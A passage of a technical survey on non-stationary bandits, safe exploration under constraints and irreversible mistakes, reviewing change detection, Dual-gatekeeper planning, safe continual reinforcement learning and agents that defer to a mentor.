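Successful detections took only about 25 steps on average. Forced tests were thousands of steps apart, too infrequent to produce such short delays, so the detectors must have relied mostly on the learner's ordinary choices. Huang and colleagues also ran their best combination for ten million steps with and without forced tests. It detected 121.8 of 126.2 changes with them and 120.9 without them, with the same average delay. Average regret was 20,729 with forced tests and 22,260 without, but there were only 20 runs of each and the results varied too much for this difference to be convincing. The difference in variation was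 more noticeable. Regret varied almost twice as much between runs without forced tests, as one would expect if the tests mainly prevent rare misses that add a lot of regret.

Forced tests are therefore unnecessary for changes that affect actions the agent already takes often, but they matter for changes confined to actions it has abandoned. In *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which the detectors received data only from forced tests. The average delay was 7,482 steps in runs of a million steps. Choosing tests according to the evidence so far, instead of taking them in a fixed order, cut the delay to 3,288 steps and reduced regret by about 13 per cent. In runs of 50,000 steps it also shortened the delay, but regret hardly changed.

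An agent with many actions doesn't always need to test all of them. If the payoff is a linear function of ten unknown numbers, ten suitably chosen actions will reveal any change in those numbers, given enough data. But suppose each action combines three items and the agent sees only the total payoff. Trying every item at least once may then miss a change, because if one item gains 0.1 and another in the same combination loses 0.1, the total stays the same. Gerogiannis and colleagues avoid this by choosing combinations so that any change that affects payoffs changes the total of at least one of them. With eight items, they need to test only eight of the 56 possible combinations.

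In *Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024), the agent tests less often the longer it goes without an alarm. With two options and one choice of settings, it starts a round of tests at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on after the last alarm. It completes about 100 rounds in 10,000 steps, so the amount of testing grows like the square root of the time since the last alarm. The drawback is that the agent takes longer to detect a change after a quiet period. Ten more rounds take 300 steps if the change comes 100 steps after the last alarm, and 2,100 steps if it comes after 10,000.

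Detectors suit abrupt changes better than rapid drift, because under rapid drift the system may never stay constant long enough to compare before and after. In simulations by Gerogiannis and colleagues, the detector had much lower regret than a discounting method when drift was slow, but discounting did better in two of three settings when drift was fast. The discounting method had an advantage, however, because it was given the true amount of drift. Keskin and Zeevi (2015) similarly recommend discounting old sales data when demand changes smoothly and testing repeatedly for a change when demand moves in bursts.

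### Changes that don't affect the best action

If B rises from 0.4 to 0.55 while A stays at 0.6, or if both options fall by 0.1, the agent should keep using A. In the integrator, more noise raises the loss but leaves the best action at −y/b, so testing the gain in response would only add to the loss.

The regret bound that Li, Hsieh and Huang give for an extended version of their method depends only on how often the best option changes. If only four in every hundred changes alter which option is best, this bound is about five times smaller than one that counts every change.

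The agent often can't tell whether a change is harmless without testing. It can ignore a fall in A from 0.6 to 0.5 if B is still worth 0.4, but its information about B may be out of date. Huang and colleagues therefore restart after any detected change, since finding the best option after a change takes about as much work as learning from the beginning. An agent can avoid that work if it knows something about what can change. For example, if A and B are two shops' prices for the same imported product, a new tariff may raise both equally, so the same shop is still cheaper.

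### When information expires too soon

A test is worthwhile only if its result stays useful for long enough to make up for what the agent loses by testing. Suppose a test improves the agent's results by g per step until the next change. If h is the chance of a change at each step and r is the rate at which the agent discounts the future, the information is worth about g/(r + h). A higher chance of change therefore reduces the value of the information in the same way as a higher discount rate.

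The shop in the previous section could identify the right demand model by charging a lower price for ten days. This test would cost about 13, and the shop would then earn an extra 4/3 a day on average. The test is worthwhile if r + h, the daily discount rate plus the daily rate at which demand changes, is below 0.1. Even a very patient shop should therefore skip it if demand changes more often than about once every ten days. A shop that discounts the future by more than 10 per cent a day should skip it even if demand never changes.

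The same reasoning applies to repeated checks. Suppose B is worth 0.9 for a while, then 0.4 for four times as long, and this cycle repeats. A is always worth 0.6, and the agent again needs about ten tries to notice each change.

| Steps B spends at 0.9 | Best gap between checks | Loss per cycle with checks | Loss per cycle using only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 52 | 312 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 100 | 300 |
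| 100 | 5 | 33 | 30 |

As B changes more often, the agent should check it more often, until the good periods last only about 120 steps. If they are shorter than that, the agent should stop checking and always use A.

Keller and Rady (1999), in *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment*, find a similarly abrupt switch in the best policy for a monopolist whose demand curve changes at random. Depending on the discount rate and how often demand changes, the monopolist should either experiment heavily and track demand well or experiment moderately and track it poorly. A small change in these rates can switch the best policy from one to the other. Under moderate experimentation, the monopolist eventually stops using some of its possible actions.

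In the shop example, suppose demand switches at random between models A and B and spends half its time in each. If demand were fixed, a shop that gave model A a probability of one third would charge the uninformative price of 6 forever. But because demand may have switched, the shop's belief drifts back towards one half, its price moves away from 6, and it starts learning again.

The same drift can also keep the shop on one side of that price. Suppose the shop starts with a belief in model A above one third and adjusts its price continuously. As the belief nears one third, the shop learns too little from sales to outweigh the drift, which pushes the belief back up. So the price stays below 6 and never reaches 7, the best price under model B, unless the shop deliberately jumps past 6.

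More frequent change can increase experimentation, up to a point. Keller and Rady (1999), in *Market experimentation in a dynamic differentiated-goods duopoly*, study two competing firms that can learn about demand by charging different prices. The firms are most likely to experiment when their environment changes fairly often, but not too often. If demand rarely changes, they have little left to learn most of the time, and if it changes constantly, what they learn soon becomes useless.

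### Controlling a system that keeps changing

Muthirayan and colleagues study linear systems rather than bandits. The system has a state that evolves over time, and its dynamics change Γ times in T steps. Their agent adds a random perturbation to every action and estimates the system's response separately in successive periods. If two estimates since the last alarm differ by more than a threshold, the agent raises an alarm and restarts the estimation. Its regret relative to a policy that switches at the right moments is at most of order Γ^(1/5) T^(4/5), ignoring logarithmic factors.

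This rate balances three sources of loss. Let σ be the typical size of the perturbation and N the length of a period. Leaving out constant factors, the perturbations add σT, delays in noticing changes add ΓN, and errors in the estimates add T/(σ√N). With T = 1,000,000 steps and Γ = 10 changes, the best choice is σ = 0.1 and N = 10,000, and each source then adds 100,000. The rate is worse than the √T of the previous section partly because Muthirayan and colleagues allow more general loss functions, so the loss from an error can be proportional to the error instead of its square.

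The guarantee requires the system to be stable at all times, so that deviations die out even if the agent does nothing. The agent must also know Γ in advance and observe each disturbance and the full loss function after it acts. The guarantee also requires further restrictions on either the losses or how disturbances enter the system.

An earlier method by Minasyan and colleagues has a regret bound of order ΓT^(2/3) for the same comparison. Ignoring constants, this bound is lower than the newer one if there are fewer than ten changes in a million steps. The newer bound is lower if there are more than ten, and it still grows more slowly than T whenever Γ does.

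In simulations, the change-point method had lower regret than the earlier method. Muthirayan and colleagues also compared it with a simpler version that had no detector and always used the latest period's estimate. The change-point method did better when both controllers used the last two disturbances, but when they used the last four, it did better in one setting and worse in another. The simulations also drew new dynamics at random at every step, so they provide little evidence about rare, abrupt changes, the main reason for using a detector.

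The stability requirement excludes the integrator, where a wrong controller could do enormous damage in 10,000 steps. But an unstable system can also reveal a change much faster. In the example at the start of this section, a single action produced a miss of almost nine standard deviations, which would trigger any reasonable detector.

If the agent responds to that observation by discarding all its data and resetting its estimate to 0, its cautious action is also 0 and it stops learning. If it instead raises the variance from 0.01 to 1 before processing the miss, its estimate goes from 1 to −0.92 in one step. It can then choose roughly the right action to bring the state back, although any safety guarantee based on the old gain no longer holds.

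## Which experiments a safety constraint allows

In the previous sections, a large enough benefit could justify any loss. A hard safety constraint instead specifies a safe set and rules out every action that might take the agent outside it, however much the agent would gain.

Suppose a hard constraint requires the integrator's state to stay between −10 and 10 because a machine breaks outside that range. A designer could instead add a penalty of 100 to the loss whenever the state leaves the range. An agent that can reduce its loss by 2 with a risky action would then take it whenever the chance of leaving the range is below 2 per cent. The designer could also limit average harm, for example to one violation per hundred steps, and the agent would use its allowed violations where they reduce its loss the most. Only the hard constraint suits a machine that a single violation would break.

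No agent can satisfy a hard constraint with certainty if the noise is normally distributed, because a large enough disturbance is always possible. Designers therefore either assume that the noise never exceeds a known bound or accept a small probability of failure.

### Actions that are safe for every possible gain

Suppose the noise in the integrator never exceeds 1 in size, the state is at 0, and the agent knows only that the gain b lies between 0.5 and 3. To stay within the limits for every such gain and every possible noise value, the agent must keep b u between -9 and 9, so it can't use an action larger than 3 in size. The largest possible gain determines this maximum action, even if the true gain is much smaller.

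Suppose the agent plays 2 and the state lands at 2.4. The noise contributed at most 1, so 2b lies between 1.4 and 3.4, and b lies between 0.7 and 1.7. If the gain is constant, the agent can rule out all other values permanently. The test widens the range of safe actions at 2.4 from [−3.8, 2.2] to [−6.7, 3.9].

Engineers call this set-membership identification. It keeps every parameter value that fits all the data and assigns no probabilities. The agent can calculate in advance what a test will rule out. Two gains can both fit the same result only if their predictions differ by at most 2, which is twice the noise bound. An action of size 2 therefore rules out every gain more than 1 away from the true one, and an action of size 4 rules out every gain more than 0.5 away. In the example, −4 was unsafe before the first test and is safe after it, so a small test can make a more informative one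 possible.

Testing can conflict with safety because it moves the state, possibly closer to a limit. But sometimes the agent has to test to stay safe. Suppose the gain is either 1 or −1. Any action larger than 1 reveals the sign, because the noise is too small to reverse the movement. An action just over 1, together with the noise, can move the state by just over 2, so the test is safe while the state is farther than that from both limits. If the agent starts at 0 and waits, noise could carry it too close to a limit within eight steps. Once it is within 1 of a limit, even doing nothing could break the machine. The agent therefore needs to test early.

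### Checking a test before carrying it out

Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, proposed a planning method that allows a test only after checking its safety and its cost. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, extended it under the name Dual-gatekeeper. The 2026 version repeats these steps throughout a mission:

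1. The planner finds a low-cost route, using the midpoint of the remaining parameter set as its estimate.
2. It designs informative manoeuvres of several lengths and pairs each one with a backup policy. It uses an information bonus to design the manoeuvres, but the bonus doesn't determine whether the agent carries them out.
3. It checks both the manoeuvre and the backup for safety, including the switch from one to the other, and discards the pair if either fails.
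4. It predicts how much more each manoeuvre would cost than its backup over the same period. It discards any manoeuvre that would take the total extra cost of exploration over a fixed budget.
5. It carries out the remaining manoeuvre that it expects to reduce uncertainty most, with a discount for longer ones. If none remains, it follows the shortest verified backup. If there is no new backup either, it continues with the last plan it committed to.

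The agent then uses the new data to shrink the parameter set and plans again. If the budget is 8 and the agent has used 5, it will reject a manoeuvre with an extra cost of 4, however informative it is. The 2025 version instead limits the cost of the whole mission, so the agent can test only if it could still finish within budget by following the backup. Both budgets apply to predicted costs, and the actual costs may be higher.

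Dual-gatekeeper ensures that a test fits the budget, but the budget doesn't measure what the information is worth. Near the end of a mission, the method may still choose a manoeuvre whose results the agent will never use. Naveed and colleagues leave the effect of reduced uncertainty on later mission costs to future work.

The method was tested in simulation on a four-rotor drone whose drag was unknown. For each planned route, the planner calculates a tube, a region that contains the drone's actual state for every drag coefficient in the set and every allowed disturbance. The tube must stay inside the safe set, and at the end of a manoeuvre it must fit inside the backup's tube. This guarantees safety if the disturbance bound is correct, the agent observes the state exactly and a backup is available at every planning step.

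The second test used a simulated racing car whose tyre grip was unknown to the controller. The table compares Dual-gatekeeper with a controller that never learns, one that learns passively and one that adds a fixed information bonus to its cost function.

| Method | Drone course 1 | Drone course 2 | Drone course 3 | Racing lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 18.68 s | 16.00 s | 15.94 s | 244.85 s |
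| Passive learning | 10.78 s | 11.76 s | 11.70 s | 77.10 s |
| Information bonus | 13.98 s | 11.96 s | 11.92 s | 77.90 s |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 9.96 s | 11.64 s | 11.54 s | 76.40 s |

Most of the improvement came from learning of any kind. Passive learning removed at least 98 per cent of the uncertainty on every course, and Dual-gatekeeper was less than a second faster than passive learning each time. The controller with the bonus ended with slightly less uncertainty than Dual-gatekeeper but was slower in all four tests. On the track it spent 71 seconds on informative driving, compared with 10.5 seconds for Dual-gatekeeper.

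Dual-gatekeeper used at most 0.81 of a budget of 12.98 on the drone courses and 0.66 of 8 on the track. The budget never came close to restricting the method, so these experiments don't show how well it works when exploration uses up most of the budget.

The racing car has no backup that is safe by construction. Each of its plans ends by switching to slow driving along the centre of the track. The planner simulates each plan 1,000 times, drawing the friction coefficient at random from the remaining set, and accepts the plan if the simulations give enough confidence that the chance of failure is below a chosen tolerance, normally 5 per cent.

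Naveed and colleagues also tried different tolerances on a slippery road. The true friction coefficient was 0.45, and the agent had narrowed it to between 0.45 and 0.58. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, the chosen plan failed in none of its simulations, and the car stayed within its limits throughout the eight-second test. With tolerances of 5 and 10 per cent, the chosen plans had failed in 22 and 66 of 1,000 simulations respectively, and the car exceeded the limit on tyre force in both tests.

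A test that averages over the remaining set and allows a 5 per cent chance of failure would pass a plan that always fails on the most slippery 2 per cent of the range and never elsewhere. If the road is that slippery, the plan is certain to fail. The drone's check requires safety for every value in the set, so it would reject this plan. The racing guarantee also covers only one planning step at a time, so it doesn't limit the chance of failure over a whole lap.

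### When a safety limit produces information

A safety limit can also make an agent learn faster. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) studies a linear-quadratic regulator in which the agent knows neither a nor b. The expected next state, ay + bu, must stay between two limits. An agent can satisfy this requirement even when the noise is normally distributed. If the noise is bounded, the requirement is equivalent to a strict limit on the state. For example, keeping the expected state within 9 of zero keeps the actual state within 10 if the noise never exceeds 1.

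In the earlier example, an agent that always plays −y can't tell a system with a = 1 and b = 0.5 from one with a = 1.5 and b = 1. A safety constraint that the expected next state must not exceed 2 can force it to act differently. If noise carries the state to 6, playing −6 would give an expected next state of 3, so the agent has to choose a more negative action. Playing −8 gives an expected next state of 2 in the first system and 1 in the second, so it is safe in both and the result helps the agent tell them apart.

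Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration" because the agent needs the informative action for safety anyway. This exploration can greatly reduce regret. To be sure of staying within the limits, the agent has to leave a margin proportional to its estimation error, and this margin can add a loss proportional to the error instead of its square.

As an earlier section showed, a loss of that kind makes regret grow like T^(2/3) if the agent has to give up reward to get information. If the safety limit keeps producing information, the error after t steps is about 1/√t, so the losses add up to only about √T.

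The 2024 paper proves the T^(2/3) rate for any sub-Gaussian noise, meaning noise whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution, or rarer. It proves the √T rate if the noise is also large enough, compared with the distance between the limits, that a single disturbance has a fixed chance of carrying the state from one limit to the region where the other limit changes the agent's action. Normally distributed noise meets this condition if the limits don't move further apart as T grows.

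Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, the second paper under that title, remove the condition on the size of the noise. They measure regret against the best truncated linear controller, which plays −ky except where a safety limit requires a different action. When the noise is large, the agent explores without adding to its regret. When the noise is small, the limits rarely affect the agent, so it can use almost the same rule as an agent without them. Over 10,000 steps, ignoring constants, it would need to correct its action for safety about 1,000 times, adding about 0.1 to its regret each time, or 100 in total. In general, no method can make regret grow more slowly than √T, because a problem with very wide limits is almost the same as one with none.

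Some of the exploration still reduces performance. Both papers' algorithms start with a warm-up period of about T^(2/3) or √T steps, in which they add small random amounts to the actions of a controller already known to be safe. The agent must have that controller from the start, and must know the distribution of the noise, the length of the run and a range that contains the true a and b. Even then, it is safe only with high probability.

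The proofs cover systems with one state variable and one action variable. In earlier work, Dean and colleagues and Li and colleagues covered larger systems, but they assumed bounded noise and achieved only the T^(2/3) rate. They also measured regret against the best linear rule that never breaks the limits, which can be a weak standard because, with unbounded noise, the only such rule is the one that cancels the whole deviation at every step.

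### What happens to a guarantee after a change

All of these guarantees assume that the parameters stay constant. If they change, what the agent learned earlier can make it more vulnerable. In the integrator example with limits at −10 and 10, a test narrowed the gain to between 0.7 and 1.7. If the gain then jumps to 3, the agent still believes that an action of 3.8 is safe when the state is 2.4. That action takes the state to 13.8, apart from noise, and breaks the machine. Before the test, the agent would have used an action of at most 2.2, which is safe even with a gain of 3.

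After this failure, no gain in the agent's set fits the data, which proves that one of its assumptions was wrong. A smaller change can be harder to notice. Suppose the gain rises to 1.9 and the same action takes the state to 9.1. This result is consistent with any gain between 1.5 and 2.03. The agent combines this range with its earlier one and narrows its set to gains between 1.5 and 1.7, which excludes the true gain.

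Dual-gatekeeper has the same weakness, because its parameter sets never grow. On the race track, the width of the friction range shrank by 99.95 per cent, from 0.6 to about 0.0003. Any larger change in friction, for example from a damp patch, would put the true value outside the range. The backup could then fail as well, because the planner had verified it only for friction values inside the range. Schiffer and Janson's algorithms also rely on error bounds that shrink with experience, so a change can invalidate their safety margins.

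If the designer knows how fast a parameter can change, the agent can widen its range of possible values at that rate. For example, if the gain can change by at most 0.1 per step, a range of 0.7 to 1.7 becomes 0.6 to 1.8 after one step without new data. The true gain stays inside the range, but the agent has fewer safe actions and has to keep testing.

This doesn't help with sudden jumps. If the gain can jump anywhere between 0.5 and 3 without warning, a hard guarantee has to cover the first action after the jump. Every action must therefore be safe for the whole range, just as it was before the agent learned anything. Data about the old gain can't justify a larger action, because the gain may already have changed.

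A change detector or an announcement lets the agent widen its set only when necessary. But a detector that relies on the system's response can't protect the agent from the action that reveals the change. By the time the agent widens its set, it may also be in a state where no action is safe for every possible gain. The next section covers this problem.

### Safe learning in changing environments

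Several proposals from 2026 try to reduce violations in changing environments without offering a hard guarantee. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) treats change too fast for the agent to follow as a safety risk in itself. A neural network summarises recent experience as a point in an abstract space, where different conditions should correspond to different points. A second network forecasts how far this point will move over the next ten updates. The method compares that distance with the shifts the agent recovered from quickly during training.

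If the forecast shift is larger than the agent can handle, the method lowers the risk it allows for each action. A shield then replaces any action whose risk exceeds the new limit with the least risky permitted one, or with a cautious fallback if none is permitted. The method can also penalise risky actions during training.

Tomashevskiy tested this on a simulated car merging onto a motorway, where the traffic conditions had a 50 per cent chance of changing at every step. Over the 1,000 steps after each change, the violation rate was 6.9 per cent for an ordinary learning agent, 5.1 per cent with the shield and 4.4 per cent with both the shield and the penalty. Between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a change, the rates were 7.0, 3.1 and 4.0 per cent respectively.

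These figures don't show how well the agent recovers from a change, because each period of 1,000 steps contained about 500 further changes. The results are also inconsistent. With the shield alone, the paper reports a highest violation rate over any 1,000 steps of 3.4 per cent, but an average of 5.1 per cent for the 1,000 steps after a change. A maximum can't be lower than an average over periods of the same length, so at least one figure doesn't match its definition. The paper also gives no full analysis of driving performance, so it is unclear how much the extra safety reduced it.

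*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a system called LILAC+ that combines this idea with two others. It adjusts requirements, such as the minimum gap between cars, to current and forecast traffic. It also converts a budget for total harm into a limit for each action. If a remaining budget of 10 has to last 200 steps, the basic limit is 0.05 per step, and the system lowers it when it forecasts more dangerous conditions.

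In the same merging task, an agent with no safety constraint averaged 165 violations, one with fixed constraints averaged 4.8, and LILAC+ averaged 1.6. Their average rewards were 178, 119 and 110. Most of the reduction in violations therefore came from having any constraint at all. Compared with fixed constraints, LILAC+ removed about two thirds of the remaining violations and reduced the reward by 8 per cent. The main comparison doesn't include a stricter fixed constraint, which might have achieved a similar result.

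LILAC+ also read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, an advantage a real car wouldn't have. Its safety argument requires accurate forecasts, correct rules for turning conditions into limits, and a safe action or fallback at every step. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that abrupt or unfamiliar changes can break these assumptions.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) study a different problem in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. An agent may forget how to behave safely in conditions it has met before. For example, a robot that has adapted to a broken leg may no longer walk well once the leg is repaired. They simulated two running robots that lost and regained legs every million steps and had to stay below a speed limit. In a third task, a robot arm had to close drawers, push buttons and turn off taps without tipping over a coffee mug.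 The agents knew when conditions changed, and the safety constraints applied only on average.

One of their methods, Safe EWC, uses elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to the parts of a neural network that mattered most for earlier tasks. It also treats safety as a penalty by subtracting five times the safety cost from the reward. The table compares it with PPO, a standard learning method, and CPO, which limits the expected safety cost. The cost reflects how long the running robots exceed the speed limit and how much the arm tilts the mug.

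| Method | Two-legged robot: reward | Safety cost | Four-legged robot: reward | Safety cost | Arm: success rate | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 2,709 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 2,690 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |

Safe EWC had the lowest safety cost of the three in every task. On the two-legged robot it also forgot less than CPO. When earlier conditions returned, its performance fell by 18 per cent of the range over which it had improved, compared with 59 per cent for CPO. With the arm, however, it rarely completed the task, so its low safety cost is weak evidence that it had learned to work safely around the mug. Obeying the speed limits is weak evidence for a similar reason, because a robot that can barely run will obey them without having learned anything about safety.

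Protecting earlier knowledge wasn't enough by itself. Coursey and colleagues tried a second method that left the reward unchanged and gave less protection to behaviour that had caused violations. Its safety cost was 6,294 on the two-legged robot, close to PPO's, and 11,209 on the four-legged one, higher than PPO's.

These methods need different kinds of information about the change. The adjustment-speed method needs forecastable changes and training examples of the agent recovering from similar ones. LILAC+ needs a way to identify the new conditions and information about which limits suit them. Safe EWC must be told when each change happens, but it can learn what is unsafe in the new conditions from its own violations, so it suits only systems that can survive them.

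## Irreversible mistakes and asking for help

Suppose an agent has to pull one of two levers on a machine. The levers look the same, and nobody has ever pulled either. One makes the machine give a reward of 1 at every later step. The other breaks the machine, so that it never gives a reward again. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

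An agent can end up in this position after its system changes. Take the integrator with limits at −10 and 10 and noise of at most 1. Suppose the state has drifted to 9.5 when the agent learns that the gain may have flipped and is now either 1 or −1. An action of −5 brings the state back to about 4.5 if the gain is 1, but breaks the machine if the gain is −1. An action of 5 does the reverse. If the agent does nothing, the machine breaks as soon as noise pushes the state up by more than 0.5. No action is safe for both gains, and the agent has no verified backup policy.

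Most regret theory deals with mistakes by averaging them over a long run. In an earlier example, the agent lost 0.2 by checking an inferior option, which adds only 0.00002 per step to the average loss over 10,000 steps. Pulling the wrong lever loses 1 at every later step, so the average loss stays close to 1 however long the run lasts. If the two levers are equally likely to be the bad one, the expected regret over T steps is about T/2 however the agent chooses. Someone with a hundred identical machines could break one and use the other lever on the rest, but an agent with a single machine can't use what it learns from breaking it.

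Some theorists avoid the problem by comparing the agent's performance only with the best it could still do from its present state. By that standard, every action is optimal for an agent with a broken machine, since none would earn it anything. Plaut and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

The agent could also ask a mentor which lever is safe. Unlike a probe, a question gives the agent information without changing the state. But it takes up the mentor's time, and it helps only if the mentor knows the answer and gives it soon enough.

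### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

Even the lenient standard is dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and can never start over. Its environment can follow any probabilistic rule that a computer could calculate, including rules that change over time. The agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could still achieve from its current situation.

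The theorem also requires what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, which is that no course of action in the agent's true environment leads to near-maximal rewards forever. The agent may still receive the maximum reward from time to time.

An asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every sequence of actions that it keeps getting the chance to try. Suppose an agent tries one sequence 50 times with poor results and never tries it again, although it keeps getting the chance. A second environment could be identical except that a 51st attempt would bring maximal rewards forever. Because the agent never makes that attempt, it cannot tell which environment it is in. Under the No Heaven assumption, its rewards stay clearly below the maximum, so in the second environment it would keep falling short of the best possible result and would not be asymptotically optimal.

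If one of those sequences has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and less than a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. Since the attempts never stop, the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually unless it permanently loses the opportunity, in which case Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated. For example, an autopilot that had no way of crashing its plane would have little control over the plane.

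The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent that could recognise permanent near-maximal rewards would have no reason to explore further. However, Cohen and colleagues note that the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time would keep trying everything even without this assumption. They also prove a version of the theorem for agents that only need to approach the best result on average over time. This version covers dangers that the agent could bring on itself in a share of its steps that does not shrink to zero.

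In the proof's second environment, the rules change at the 51st attempt. The theorem therefore extends the earlier problem of the abandoned option. An agent that must be ready for every possible change has to keep checking everything, including actions that could destroy it.

Cohen and colleagues accept that real agents don't need to be asymptotically optimal. They discuss AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward under a prior covering all computable environments. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring when it judges that the risk of continuing is too high to be worthwhile.

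They illustrate this with a simpler agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. At the start, the agent thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the second action already gives a reward and a 50 per cent chance that it never will. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying it once raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 per cent sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries it again. It may miss out on twice the reward forever, which is the kind of incomplete learning described earlier. Incomplete learning may be reasonable when exploration can be fatal.

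The theorem also gives no timescale for destruction, and it doesn't apply to an agent whose designer can rule out most environments in advance. Such an agent's safety depends on the designer being right about what can change.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. Mentee has beliefs about both its environment and the mentor's policy. It calculates how much it expects those beliefs to change if the mentor takes over for periods of different lengths. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs.

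Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can only gain a finite amount of information. If it kept deferring with some fixed probability, it would keep expecting to gain a fixed amount of information, and the total would eventually exceed that limit.

The mentor has to be safe, but it doesn't have to be good at the task or recognise every danger. A human mentor might never carry out a complicated and disastrous sequence of actions simply because they are unfamiliar with it, even if they wouldn't have spotted the danger when someone else tried it. The proof covers only the safety of Mentee's exploration. Mentee can still make a fatal mistake while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

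They tested an approximate version in a simulated 10 by 10 grid. Some cells held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time, and others traps that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where all the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor or any of the three asymptotically optimal agents tested, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. This shows that an agent can outperform a safe but aimless mentor, at least when the mentor knows where all the traps are and the traps never move.

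Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to make the agent careful between consultations too. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as some large negative number, such as −100. If the agent is used to getting 0.9 per step, it will reject a new scheme that would give 1 with a probability of 99 per cent and −100 otherwise, because the expected reward is −0.01. If even its best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, it lets a mentor act. It also hands over control to the mentor at random times, less often but for longer as time goes on.

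The agent's results provably approach or exceed those of its best mentor on almost all steps. A second proof shows that only a mentor, and not the agent's own reward-maximising policy, can be the first to cause an event that has a simple enough description. Like AIXI, the agent is an idealisation that no computer could run exactly.

The random handovers also become less frequent very slowly. Under the proof's schedule, with a discount factor of 0.99, the agent at step one million starts a handover about once every 100 steps that it controls itself. Each handover lasts about 230 steps, so the mentor would still be in control about 70 per cent of the time.

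### Keeping the total risk low

An agent can take very small risks and still be likely to fail eventually. If it has a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is only 37 per cent. Under ordinary regret, this is an average loss of 0.001 per step, which looks very good.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that tries to maximize its probability of avoiding catastrophe over a whole run, which is the product of its chances of avoiding it at each step. At each step, the agent observes a situation and then either acts or asks a mentor, who tells it what to do. It never observes how risky an action was, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened. Its regret is the mentor's probability of getting through the whole run without catastrophe minus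 its own.

Plaut and colleagues want both this regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the run gets longer. This requires the total risk over the run to shrink, not just the average risk per step.

The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's old answers to situations it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, meaning that the mentor's answer for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The extra risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some constant L. For example, if L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.01, using the old answer adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

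The first result is that this assumption isn't enough. In the worst case, any agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps will almost certainly cause a catastrophe if it runs long enough, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a run of a million steps. It has to guess in at least 90 per cent of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of getting through the run is about 1 in 77,000.

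The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. An example is the class of policies that brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, provided the situations don't cluster too tightly around the unknown threshold. For such classes, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking for help both approach zero.

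The algorithm gives more weight to the candidate policies that have agreed with the mentor so far, and draws one at each step to propose an action. The agent takes that action if the mentor has already recommended it in a similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. It also asks on some random steps to keep the weights accurate. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking about unfamiliar situations makes each mistake less dangerous than it could otherwise be.

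The number of questions the agent asks and its regret both depend heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. In a run of a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the agent asks about 100,000 questions and has a regret of 0.01 if one number is enough. With ten numbers, it asks about 720,000 questions and still has a regret of 0.52. The agent has to cover the whole space of situations with questions, and that space grows very quickly with each added number.

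In this model, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe, and its regret measures its actions against the mentor's in the same situations. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues study an agent that also earns rewards and whose actions determine which states it reaches, sometimes irreversibly. They compare it with a mentor that starts in the same state but then acts independently. If the mentor pulls the good lever and the agent pulls the bad one, the agent's regret grows at every later step.

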